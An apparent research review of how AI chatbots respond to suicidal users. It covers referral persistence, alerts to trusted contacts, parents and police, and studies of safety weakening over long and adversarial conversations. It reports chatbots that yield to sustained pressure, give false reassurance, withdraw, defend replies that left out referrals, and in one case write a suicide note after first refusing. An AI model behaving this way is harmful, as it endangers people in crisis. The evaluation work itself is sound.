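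Most chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' 2026 test no longer withdrew. Fourteen of the 17 offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The exceptions were Grok 4.7 and two versions of Gemini Flash, which also kept recommending help the longest. Rein and colleagues found a more extreme form of withdrawal in one model, which a test that counts refusals as safe would have scored as safe. The model returned no text at all in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

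### How persistent a chatbot should be

Repeating a hotline number is not enough after a user refuses help. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help in nearly every reply after a refusal, but it asked about the user's safety in only 2% of them. Repeating the number gives a user who has already turned it down twice no new reason to call, and it doesn't reveal whether the danger has grown.

Dropping referrals after the first refusal is also hard to defend. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 responded to a disclosure with crisis lines for the United States and Britain. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, the chatbot wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In the same message, it asked about safety but didn't suggest contacting anyone. In general, the sooner a chatbot stopped referring users, the more often it presented itself as their source of support (a rank correlation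 of −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Gatekeepers learn to connect the person with others instead.

Nobody yet knows how many times a chatbot should recommend help, because these studies measured what chatbots wrote and not whether users sought help. A user could close the chat if pressed too hard, or become surer that nobody else can help if the chatbot presses too little. The best approach may also depend on why the user refuses help. Someone who dislikes phone calls might accept a text service, but someone who had a frightening experience in hospital may need to talk about that first.

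Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of their own that had missed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose their own. When the missing step was a referral or another resource, 39.4% of their explanations included the claim that leaving it out was right. These judgements do not settle which reply is better, and Rein and colleagues leave that decision to clinicians.

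A trial could partly answer the question by randomly assigning users to different approaches and asking them a week later whether they had contacted anyone. It would need human supervision, since some participants could be in danger, and it might have to start with people who have only a passive wish to be dead.

Until such results exist, it is reasonable for each reply after a refusal to try something new. The chatbot can ask what puts the user off, then suggest a smaller step, such as texting a friend or sitting in the same room as someone else. It can also help the user make their surroundings safer, which doesn't require contacting anyone. GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, so models can do it, though Grok 4.7 gave it in none. If the user has expressed intent, every reply should still include a way to reach emergency help. If they have expressed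 only a passive wish to be dead, the chatbot can leave the referral aside for a few turns and raise it again before the conversation ends.

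## Bringing in hotlines, relatives and human reviewers

A chatbot can involve other people in a crisis in several ways. The table starts with the least intrusive.

| Step | Who decides | What other people learn | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a helpline number | The software shows it; the user chooses whether to use it | Nothing | Irritation; the user may stop reading such messages |
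| Offer a one-tap call or text | The user | What the user tells the helpline | At most, an unnecessary call |
| Draft a message for the user to send | The user | What the user agrees to send | Very little, since the user can discard the draft |
| Alert a person the user chose earlier | The company, with the user's advance consent | That suicide came up | A frightened friend and an awkward conversation |
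| Alert a parent | The company, once the family has linked accounts | That the teenager may be in acute distress | Lost trust; danger if the parent is violent |
| Call emergency services | The company, possibly against the user's wishes | The user's identity, location and apparent danger | A police visit, and possibly a forced hospital stay |

The user controls the first three steps, so a chatbot can offer them on much weaker evidence than it needs for the last three.

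Saltz and Leibowicz note that some hotlines call the police if they judge a caller to be in imminent danger. Some people avoid hotlines for this reason, especially if they fear a forced hospital stay or belong to a group at higher risk of police violence. If a user raises this concern, the chatbot should not promise that a helpline will keep everything confidential. It can suggest a service with a known policy on calling the police, or talking to a friend.

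### Helpline directories and company practice

Chatbots don't always give users a helpline number that works in their country. Saltz and Leibowicz compared company practices in February 2026 and collected sample replies. One chatbot listed numbers for the United States, Canada and Britain and referred everyone else to Find a Helpline, an international directory. Another declined in one sentence and linked to the International Association for Suicide Prevention. In either case, a user in Kenya would have to leave the chat and search for a number.

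Anthropic's banner avoids this by drawing on ThroughLine's international network, and OpenAI also shows local helplines. The companion app Character.AI works with ThroughLine too, but an interviewer for Crisis Now needed several clicks to reach the contacts. Other companies did less. Meta let developers who build on its Llama models decide whether to show a banner, xAI's Grok reportedly gave crisis resources inconsistently, and DeepSeek had no public policy on suicide.

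A directory should also list each service's languages and opening hours, and whether it accepts texts. The chatbot should ask which country the user is in, because a guess based on their internet connection can be wrong.

### Whether people follow a referral

Most people who find a crisis line through a web search don't call it, and by some counts more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz describe four stages at which people drop out: recognising the problem, disclosing it, getting a referral and gaining access to care. If 70% of people got through each stage, only 24% would reach care.

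A "warm handoff", in which one helper introduces the person directly to the next, may reduce these losses. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study by Anand and Desai (2023) in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But the study was correlational, so the families who got a personal introduction may already have been more likely to attend. The mental-health service was also in the same clinic as the children's doctor, whereas a chatbot usually refers people to a service they have never dealt with.

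In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a person. In an NPR story, MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, suggested letting a trained human join the chat. With the user's permission, the chatbot could write a short summary for the counsellor, let the user correct it, and keep talking until the counsellor replied. This would help people who refuse to call because they would have to explain everything to a stranger. It would also be expensive, because if 5% of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT each week accepted, counsellors would have 60,000 extra conversations a week.

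### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to offer an alert to a chosen person on May 7, 2026. It describes the feature in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and on a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. It works in six steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Otherwise the user can choose someone else.
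3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If they flag one, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

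The warning in step 4 is a good safeguard against secret reporting. OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to reviewers or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning. But because the warning comes before the human check, people the software flagged by mistake will also see it. They will learn that a stranger may read what they wrote, even if their contact is never notified.

Users can also remove their contact at any time, so OpenAI needs a rule for those who do so right after the warning. Sending the notice anyway would override their withdrawal of consent, but cancelling it would let someone who has decided to die switch off the safeguard.

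Even a fast human review can take an hour, which is a long time in a suicidal crisis, so the chatbot has to keep talking to the user in the meantime.

The contact also has to find out how serious the danger is, because the notice doesn't mention whether the user has a plan. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI advises contacts to listen, ask directly about suicide and call emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. If they can't reach the user, they can try someone else who might be able to check on the user. This advice is similar to gatekeeper training, which has raised people's knowledge more than it has changed what they do. A notice might work better than a course because it names one person and prompts the contact to act now, but this needs testing.

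### What is known about its use

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. Without figures for enrolled users, notices sent and contacts who reached the user, outsiders can't tell whether the feature has helped anyone.

Many users may not know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI explained that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. Users who wait for that suggestion have to choose someone, send an invitation and wait for an answer in the middle of a crisis. Wilcox would prefer to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

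The psychologist Ursula Whiteside's nonprofit runs peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups, members said they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. They already knew how much others could help, so their answers may not apply to someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot may not be able to overcome that. Wilcox also warned that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress, and that a user can avoid the feature by opening another account.

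High enrolment would strain the reviewers. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week had named a contact, reviewers would face about 12,000 conversations a week, or 71 an hour. At ten minutes each, 12 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, and several times as many if most flags were false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing messages on ChatGPT. OpenAI should publish how often it meets its one-hour target, including at night.

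### Alerts to parents

In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, but parents cannot read the conversations (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026).

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that these alerts often failed to arrive. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

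Two alerts for 450 prompts does not mean the system catches 0.4% of real cases, because some prompts may not have called for an alert and several may have belonged to the same conversation. The result from the new accounts is more worrying because the testers were explicit and most parents would expect an alert in that situation.

Unreliable alerts can also give parents false confidence. Suppose a parent puts the chance that their child is suicidal at 2%, and the system catches one case in ten. If no alert comes, the chance is still 1.8%. OpenAI should tell parents plainly that the lack of an alert is not a sign that their child is safe.

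Some teenagers would be in more danger if their parents knew about the crisis, for example because it involves something they have hidden at home. A reviewer who sees signs of this should be able to alert another adult or a child protection service instead. A teenager could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the family links its accounts.

### Telling the police about self-harm

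In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy appears unchanged for adults. In its April 2026 account of its safety policies, OpenAI wrote that it notifies police of an imminent and credible risk to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help themselves. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm to the police.

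OpenAI announced an exception for minors in September 2025. If a user under 18 is suicidal, the company will try to reach the user's parents, and if it can't, it will contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm (*ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, Dexerto). Sam Altman had called this kind of step "very reasonable" (*OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*, ConsumerAffairs).

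OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, and its announcement was about violence and weapons. But the total is too small for the company to be routinely reporting suicidal users to the police. Even if every referral had concerned suicide, that would be about 15 a week, a tiny fraction of the users who show signs of suicidal intent.

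A narrow exception for adults would be easiest to defend when someone has said they are about to act, a human reviewer finds this credible, and nobody else can reach them. The company would also need to know where the person is. It should ask for an ambulance or, where one exists, a mental-health crisis team.

### What Sophie Rottenberg's death suggests

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. She had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations months after her death (MPR News).

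When Rottenberg told ChatGPT she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the long list of bullet points was easy to ignore. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg but later wrote one.

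Her case supports the argument for alerts because people who could have helped were close by. She was living with her parents, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have told the people around her more and might still be alive. Reiley told RTÉ that if someone names a day on which they will kill themselves, the chatbot should alert the authorities. Naming a day is strong evidence of danger, but since her daughter lived at home, a message to her parents would probably have brought help sooner than a report to the police.

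Rottenberg, however, instructed ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*. She might never have named a trusted contact, and if she had expected ChatGPT to report her, she might have told it nothing. She might have lost little by staying silent, since confiding in the chatbot did not lead anyone to help her, but someone whom a chatbot would have persuaded to call a friend could lose much more.

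Whether automatic alerts would help more people overall depends on how many they deter from confiding. Suppose 100 people in danger confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, and 10 of them get help as a result. If alerts raised the share who get help from 10% to 20%, more people would get help as long as more than half still confided. If alerts raised it only to 12%, the gain would disappear once 17 of the 100 stopped confiding. An opt-in feature such as Trusted Contact should deter fewer people, but it leaves out those who don't enrol.

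ChatGPT could also have done more without telling anyone. Rottenberg already had a therapist, so advice to find one didn't help her much. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and helped her find a way to tell them. It could have offered to turn what she had written into a few sentences for her next appointment, and she could have edited, sent or deleted them.

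## Why safe behaviour weakens as a conversation grows longer

ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg and later wrote one. Such a change can have several explanations. Even if a chatbot's failure rate stays the same, it is more likely to write at least one bad reply over hundreds of replies than over a few. It may also get worse at detecting danger as the conversation grows, or it may still detect the danger but stop enforcing a boundary it enforced earlier. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it didn't say which of these had happened.

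### More replies mean more chances to fail

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful throughout a conversation. The chance that 100 replies are all safe is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A user who receives 100 replies therefore has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, even though the failure rate stays constant. After 200 replies, the chance is 63%. To keep the risk below 1% over 200 replies, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate to about one reply in 20,000.

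This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster in certain conversations. If one reply in ten was harmful in 5% of conversations and no replies were harmful in the rest, the overall rate would still be 0.5%. Only about 5% of users would get a harmful reply within 100 replies, but those users would get about ten each.

Data from a voice assistant for older adults suggest that failures often cluster within sessions. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 replies (10.5%) as some form of drift. Sessions averaged about ten replies, so if replies had drifted independently at that rate, about two-thirds of the 449 sessions would have contained drift, but only 160 (36%) did.

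In the voice assistant's mental-health check-ins, drift was rare at first and peaked at about 20% of replies when the session was 70 to 80% complete. The share of conversations with at least one failure always grows with length, so it is a poor measure of drift. To detect drift, a tester has to compare the share of bad replies at turn 10 with the share at turn 200.

### Detection at 200 turns and beyond

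*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect suicidal ideation less well later in a conversation. The researchers inserted 400 clinician-validated statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, after 0 to 200 turns of five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation. The task was the same at every depth, so a lower score at 200 turns cannot be due to more chances to fail. The researchers also preregistered their plan, which limits their scope to report only results that suit a theory.

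F1 scores fell as conversations grew longer in every model family. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores still fell. The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

A strong model that has lost some accuracy may still detect more than a weak one that has lost none, so a designer should look at a model's score at the conversation length its users reach, as well as how fast the score falls. The comparison with the eight clinicians doesn't mean that a chatbot is safer than a clinician, because they only labelled text. In a real session they could have asked the patient what a remark meant.

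F1 also combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, though their consequences are very different. A detector that scores 0.86 could be catching about 75% of the real cases with no false alarms, or catching all of them while a quarter of its flags are false. For a crisis banner, the second detector would be much better. Developers who repeat this test on their own product should report sensitivity and specificity separately at each depth.

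Kalinich and colleagues then tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The decline depended on what the conversation contained and where it was heading, not on its length alone. F1 fell most when the preceding text was adversarial, meaning designed to undermine the model's safeguards.

### What happens when a user keeps asking

Detecting a crisis doesn't help if the chatbot eventually does what it first refused to do. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how often this happens when a user keeps asking. The study tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

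The table shows the percentage of safe replies. Depth counts messages from both sides after the opening request, so a conversation at depth 101 contains 51 chatbot replies.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
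| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

To measure failure rates at depth 11, the researchers generated two versions of every message on both sides, which produced 2,048 possible conversations from each starting point, and repeated this ten times. For depth 101, they followed 2,500 single conversations per model and request. These are failure rates at a given depth, so the repeated-chance effect cannot explain the decline.

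Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by depth 11 and to about 30% by depth 101. About 70% of the decline happened within the first dozen messages. Developers who test only the first message would miss this decline, but they would see most of it if they tested six exchanges.

The results are weaker evidence of how a commercial chatbot would treat someone in a suicidal crisis, because all three models are small and neither request concerned suicide. Few people in distress repeat a dangerous request 50 times, and a simulated adversary, unlike a person, never gets tired or changes its mind. The rates also depend on one automated classifier, which may misjudge partial refusals. Salmani and Lewis chose the requests to show that such a decline can happen, and they do not estimate how common it is. They also state that they have not shown that length alone causes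 the decline, because the user's arguments and the chatbot's earlier replies accumulated along with the number of turns.

### Comforting replies that go too far

Many boundary failures in mental-health conversations look like kindness. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots would promise that everything would be fine, take on the role of a therapist, present themselves as the user's main support, give direct medical advice, confirm a harmful belief or condone self-harm. GPT-5.2 played 50 simulated patients, each of whom talked with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 rounds of one patient message and one reply. GPT-5.2 also judged the replies, and each conversation ended at the first breach.

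When the simulated patient followed a planned script that gradually became more demanding, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at round 9.21. When the patient adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply and pressed on any sign of weakness, the breach rate was almost the same (88%), but the first breach came at round 4.64 on average. About half of all breaches were promises of certainty, and permissive language about self-harm was much rarer.

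A promise such as "you'll definitely be fine" may persuade someone in danger that they don't need help. In people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, it can relieve anxiety briefly but strengthen the habit of seeking reassurance, so the next request comes sooner.

The study ended every conversation at its first breach, so it cannot directly compare failure rates early and late in the same conversation, but the timing of the breaches gives a clue. If the chance of a breach had been the same in every round, a breach rate of 87.3% over 20 rounds would mean a chance of about 10% per round, and the average first breach would have come at about round 7.3. With the planned script it came nearly two rounds later, so breaches became more likely as the conversation went on. But the patients' demands also grew. They opened with everyday subjects, such as a busy shift at a café, which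 gave the chatbots little reason to breach anything. The late breaches may therefore reflect harder questions rather than a decline in the chatbots' safety.

The pattern reversed when simulated patients adapted to exploit the chatbot's weaknesses. If the chance of a breach had been the same in every round, the first breach would have come at about round 7.2 on average, but it came at round 4.64. Most of the conversations that failed did so quickly once the patient began exploiting those weaknesses.

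### How risk builds up over ten exchanges

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test with a wider range of simulated users. It combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A conversation lasted at most ten exchanges and stopped earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. An LLM judge scored every chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

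The scores rose as conversations progressed, steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. The average may understate the rise, because conversations that failed early were not there to raise the later scores. But the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the scores would probably rise less with ordinary users.

The researchers attribute the rise to what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that seem supportive individually reinforce the user's particular problem. Agreeing that an experience was meaningful might comfort a grieving user, but it can strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis. The user then states the belief more firmly, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things got much safer replies.

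The conversations differed widely in ways that average scores don't show. The 810 conversations fell into four groups: some stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost at once and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall score of 1.02, close to the minimum, while Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family.

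Both the user and the judge were language models, but 27 clinicians rated a sample of exchanges, and in 80% of their ratings they judged the exchange broadly plausible or indistinguishable from a genuine one. The clinicians' risk ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with the judge's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41). Because clinicians often disagree about replies, this agreement is weak support for any single score from the judge but reasonable support for a trend across thousands of scores.

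### Real conversations with 350 earlier messages

Simulated conversations are tidier than real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. The original replies came mostly from GPT-4o. The researchers took stretches of up to 20 messages, gave a newer model the transcript up to one of the user's messages, and had an LLM judge score the model's reply. At the next step, the model again received the original transcript, without its own earlier replies.

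The researchers tested the effect of context by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal ideation, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with the short context and in 41.1% with 350 more messages. The model almost never actively helped users to harm themselves or others, and longer context had no clear effect on how often it did. A test that checks only for dangerous content would therefore have missed the drop in protective replies. It would also miss a chatbot that withdraws from the user, as OLMo-2-32b did in the study by Judd and colleagues.

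The increase of 11 percentage points is less certain than it looks, partly because the stretches used to measure discouragement of self-harm came from only six people. The two percentages also cover somewhat different sets of conversations, because only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add, and people who write that much may differ from the rest. In earlier checks, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on about 78% of labels. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on a fixed set of conversations for delusional replies and discouraging violence, but not for discouraging self-harm.

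### When a longer conversation helps

A longer conversation also gives a chatbot more evidence about the user's condition, so some models become safer as it continues. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who progresses from odd experiences to psychosis. Four raters judged each day whether the model was treating the situation as a possible mental-health problem.

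Claude Opus 4.5 did so from day 5, and consistently from day 10. Claude Opus 4.1 changed suddenly on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and did not mention it again as the user deteriorated.

Chatbots did not always protect the user after recognising a problem. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the situation as a mental-health problem from day 21, but it never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, even though the user's delusions had come to involve it.

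The study shows that some models can keep responding safely over 30 exchanges while a user gets worse. It cannot show that length improves detection, because each model had only one conversation and the user's messages became more obviously psychotic over the month, which made the problem easier to spot. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also found that a long conversation history affects some models differently from others. It compared replies to a simulated user with delusions at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores.

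Ordinary long conversations may do little harm. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), one group of simulated users used delusion-related language more often as their conversations with chatbots went on, but a control group's use of it stayed level or fell slightly. These scores describe the simulated users' messages, not the chatbots' replies, but they fit Kalinich and colleagues' finding that content matters more than the number of turns.

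### Training on short exchanges

According to Salmani and Lewis, tests with a single prompt underestimate failures, likely because training examples are short and real conversations are long. This mismatch would also explain why detection declined in every model family that Kalinich and colleagues tested, since the whole industry has trained models in similar ways. But the models also share the same basic design, which could equally explain the decline.

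In the tests of up to 1,500 turns, different kinds of long text caused different amounts of decline, which suggests that unfamiliar length is not the main problem. Short training examples may still leave a model with habits that are easy to disrupt, so that the wrong kind of conversation does more damage than it otherwise would. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean training two copies of a model on the same safety lessons, one through single exchanges and the other through conversations of several hundred turns, and comparing them at each conversation length.

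### Instructions buried under later text

The system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text as a conversation grows. Kalinich and colleagues tested whether this matters by restating the instructions late in the conversation. Doing so raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts, recovering a median of 89% of what the models had lost. Under adversarial context, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38% of the loss.

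This is the best evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the researchers changed only the instructions. The 89% recovery in the therapy transcripts after the instructions were repeated also means that the models could still recognise suicidal ideation late in a conversation.

Dividing each gain by its recovery rate suggests that the models had lost roughly 0.13 in the therapy transcripts and 0.21 under adversarial context, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide. Something besides buried instructions must account for most of the loss under adversarial context.

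Length alone cannot explain dilution, because harmless and adversarial text of the same length would then weaken the instructions equally. The later text probably has to compete with the instructions, for instance by introducing a different task or setting a different pattern for normal answers. The models in this experiment were labelling statements, so it does not show whether a reminder works as well for a chatbot that is comforting someone.

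### Consistency with earlier replies

Because the transcript includes the chatbot's own replies, one bad reply may make another more likely. If the chatbot has called a user's despair reasonable, the most natural continuation is to agree again.

A single bad reply can affect several later ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by replacing the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 out of 10 for concern with a safer version, then comparing how the conversation continued from each. The chatbot's next reply was safer after the replacement. Over the following five exchanges, concern scores were on average 0.41 points lower, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading.

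The effect is small on a ten-point scale, and part of it may have occurred because the simulated user, which also received the safer reply, answered more calmly.

In the long conversations Salmani and Lewis studied, the simulated adversary's messages became less openly harmful, yet the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If the chatbot had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have improved. A plausible explanation is that the earlier refusals, concessions and unsafe answers in the transcript also influenced it. But an adversary can still pursue a harmful aim through a message that a classifier labels as safe, such as a polite follow-up question about an earlier answer.

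Moore and colleagues found that earlier replies account for only part of the decline in safe behaviour. They used a regression to estimate the effect of added context while holding constant how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Another 100 messages still lowered GPT-5.4's rate of discouraging harm by about four percentage points and raised its rate of delusional replies by about the same amount. The extra messages came from troubled conversations, so this remaining effect could be due to what users wrote as much as to length.

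A model that takes over a bad transcript does not have to continue in the same way, either. The original chatbots gave delusional replies 86.2% of the time in the selected stretches. When GPT-5.4 took over the same conversations, it did so 15.6% of the time.

### Yielding to pressure

A user who argues, pleads or accuses the chatbot of not caring gives it many chances to be sycophantic. The kind of pressure also matters. In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, patients got the chatbot to breach a boundary in about half as many rounds when they adapted to its replies as when they did not. The patients, models and maximum conversation length were the same in both conditions.

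Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar effect from a single message. They took the user message that came just before the chatbot's first highly concerning reply, rewrote it to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer both versions. The answers to the calmer version were much safer. The conversation before that message was identical, so its length and the chatbot's earlier replies can't explain the difference. The user's latest message therefore strongly affects how safe the reply is, but a calmer message is also easier to answer safely, so this result doesn't show that the chatbot can resist a hard one.

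Models can also drift without pressure from the user. In the psychotherapy transcripts, detection declined even though nobody was trying to wear the models down. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. These were not mental-health conversations, but a user who explains at length why life is pointless also gives the chatbot a lot of one-sided text. The chatbot could move towards that view even if the user never asks it to agree.

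### Finding the cause in a particular chatbot

To look for the cause of a bad reply at the end of a long conversation, a developer can change one thing in the conversation and generate the reply again. The developer can restate the chatbot's instructions just before the user's last message, replace the chatbot's earlier mistakes with good replies, soften the user's arguments, or swap the middle of the conversation for harmless text of the same length. Each version needs perhaps 100 attempts, because replies vary from run to run.

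The developer also has to regenerate the reply from the unchanged conversation, as a comparison. When conversations are chosen because they went wrong, some of them will have gone wrong by chance, so a second attempt will usually look better whatever the developer changes. When Moore and colleagues gave the same conversations again to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original transcripts, delusional replies fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. They attribute the drop partly to having selected harmful conversations and partly to their test leaving out features of the original product, such as its system prompt and memory. A developer who had added a new safeguard before that second run, without this comparison, could have credited the safeguard with the whole improvement.

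## Keeping the chatbot's behaviour steady over a long conversation

Companies that train their own models can try to prevent drift by changing the model. Other developers can repeat the chatbot's instructions, add a second model, shorten the transcript or limit how long people talk. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Training on long conversations

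A developer can train the model on conversations as long as those it will have with users. To keep the cost down, the developer can give the model a 200-turn transcript and grade only its next reply. Some of these transcripts should already contain bad replies, so that the model also learns to stop following a bad pattern.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that newer models behave better over many turns than older ones. But each new model differs from the last in many ways, so these results don't show how much long training examples contribute.

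A new model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic (2026) described some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed them by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai and left the training fix to future models. A developer who relies on training alone may have to wait months for a fix.

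### Anthropic's recovery test

In late 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could improve a conversation that had already gone wrong. It used real conversations in which users had discussed mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm. Users had shared these through a feedback button, and older Claude models had sometimes handled them badly. A newer model continued each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a method Anthropic calls prefilling. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written.

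The table compares the results with two other tests of the same models. The single-message scores cover requests with a clear risk. In the multi-turn test, Anthropic checked, for example, whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. All figures are percentages of appropriate responses, and no model had a system prompt.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn conversation | Recovery |
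|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The two Opus models differ by only 1.4 points on single messages but by 55 points on recovery, so a developer who compared them only on single messages would have seen almost no reason to prefer the newer one.

Repeated chances to fail explain only part of Opus 4.1's low multi-turn score. If it had failed independently in 2.8% of replies, as it did on single messages, about 65% of 15-reply conversations would have contained no failure, but it scored 56%. The comparison is rough because each reply also has to do more in the multi-turn test.

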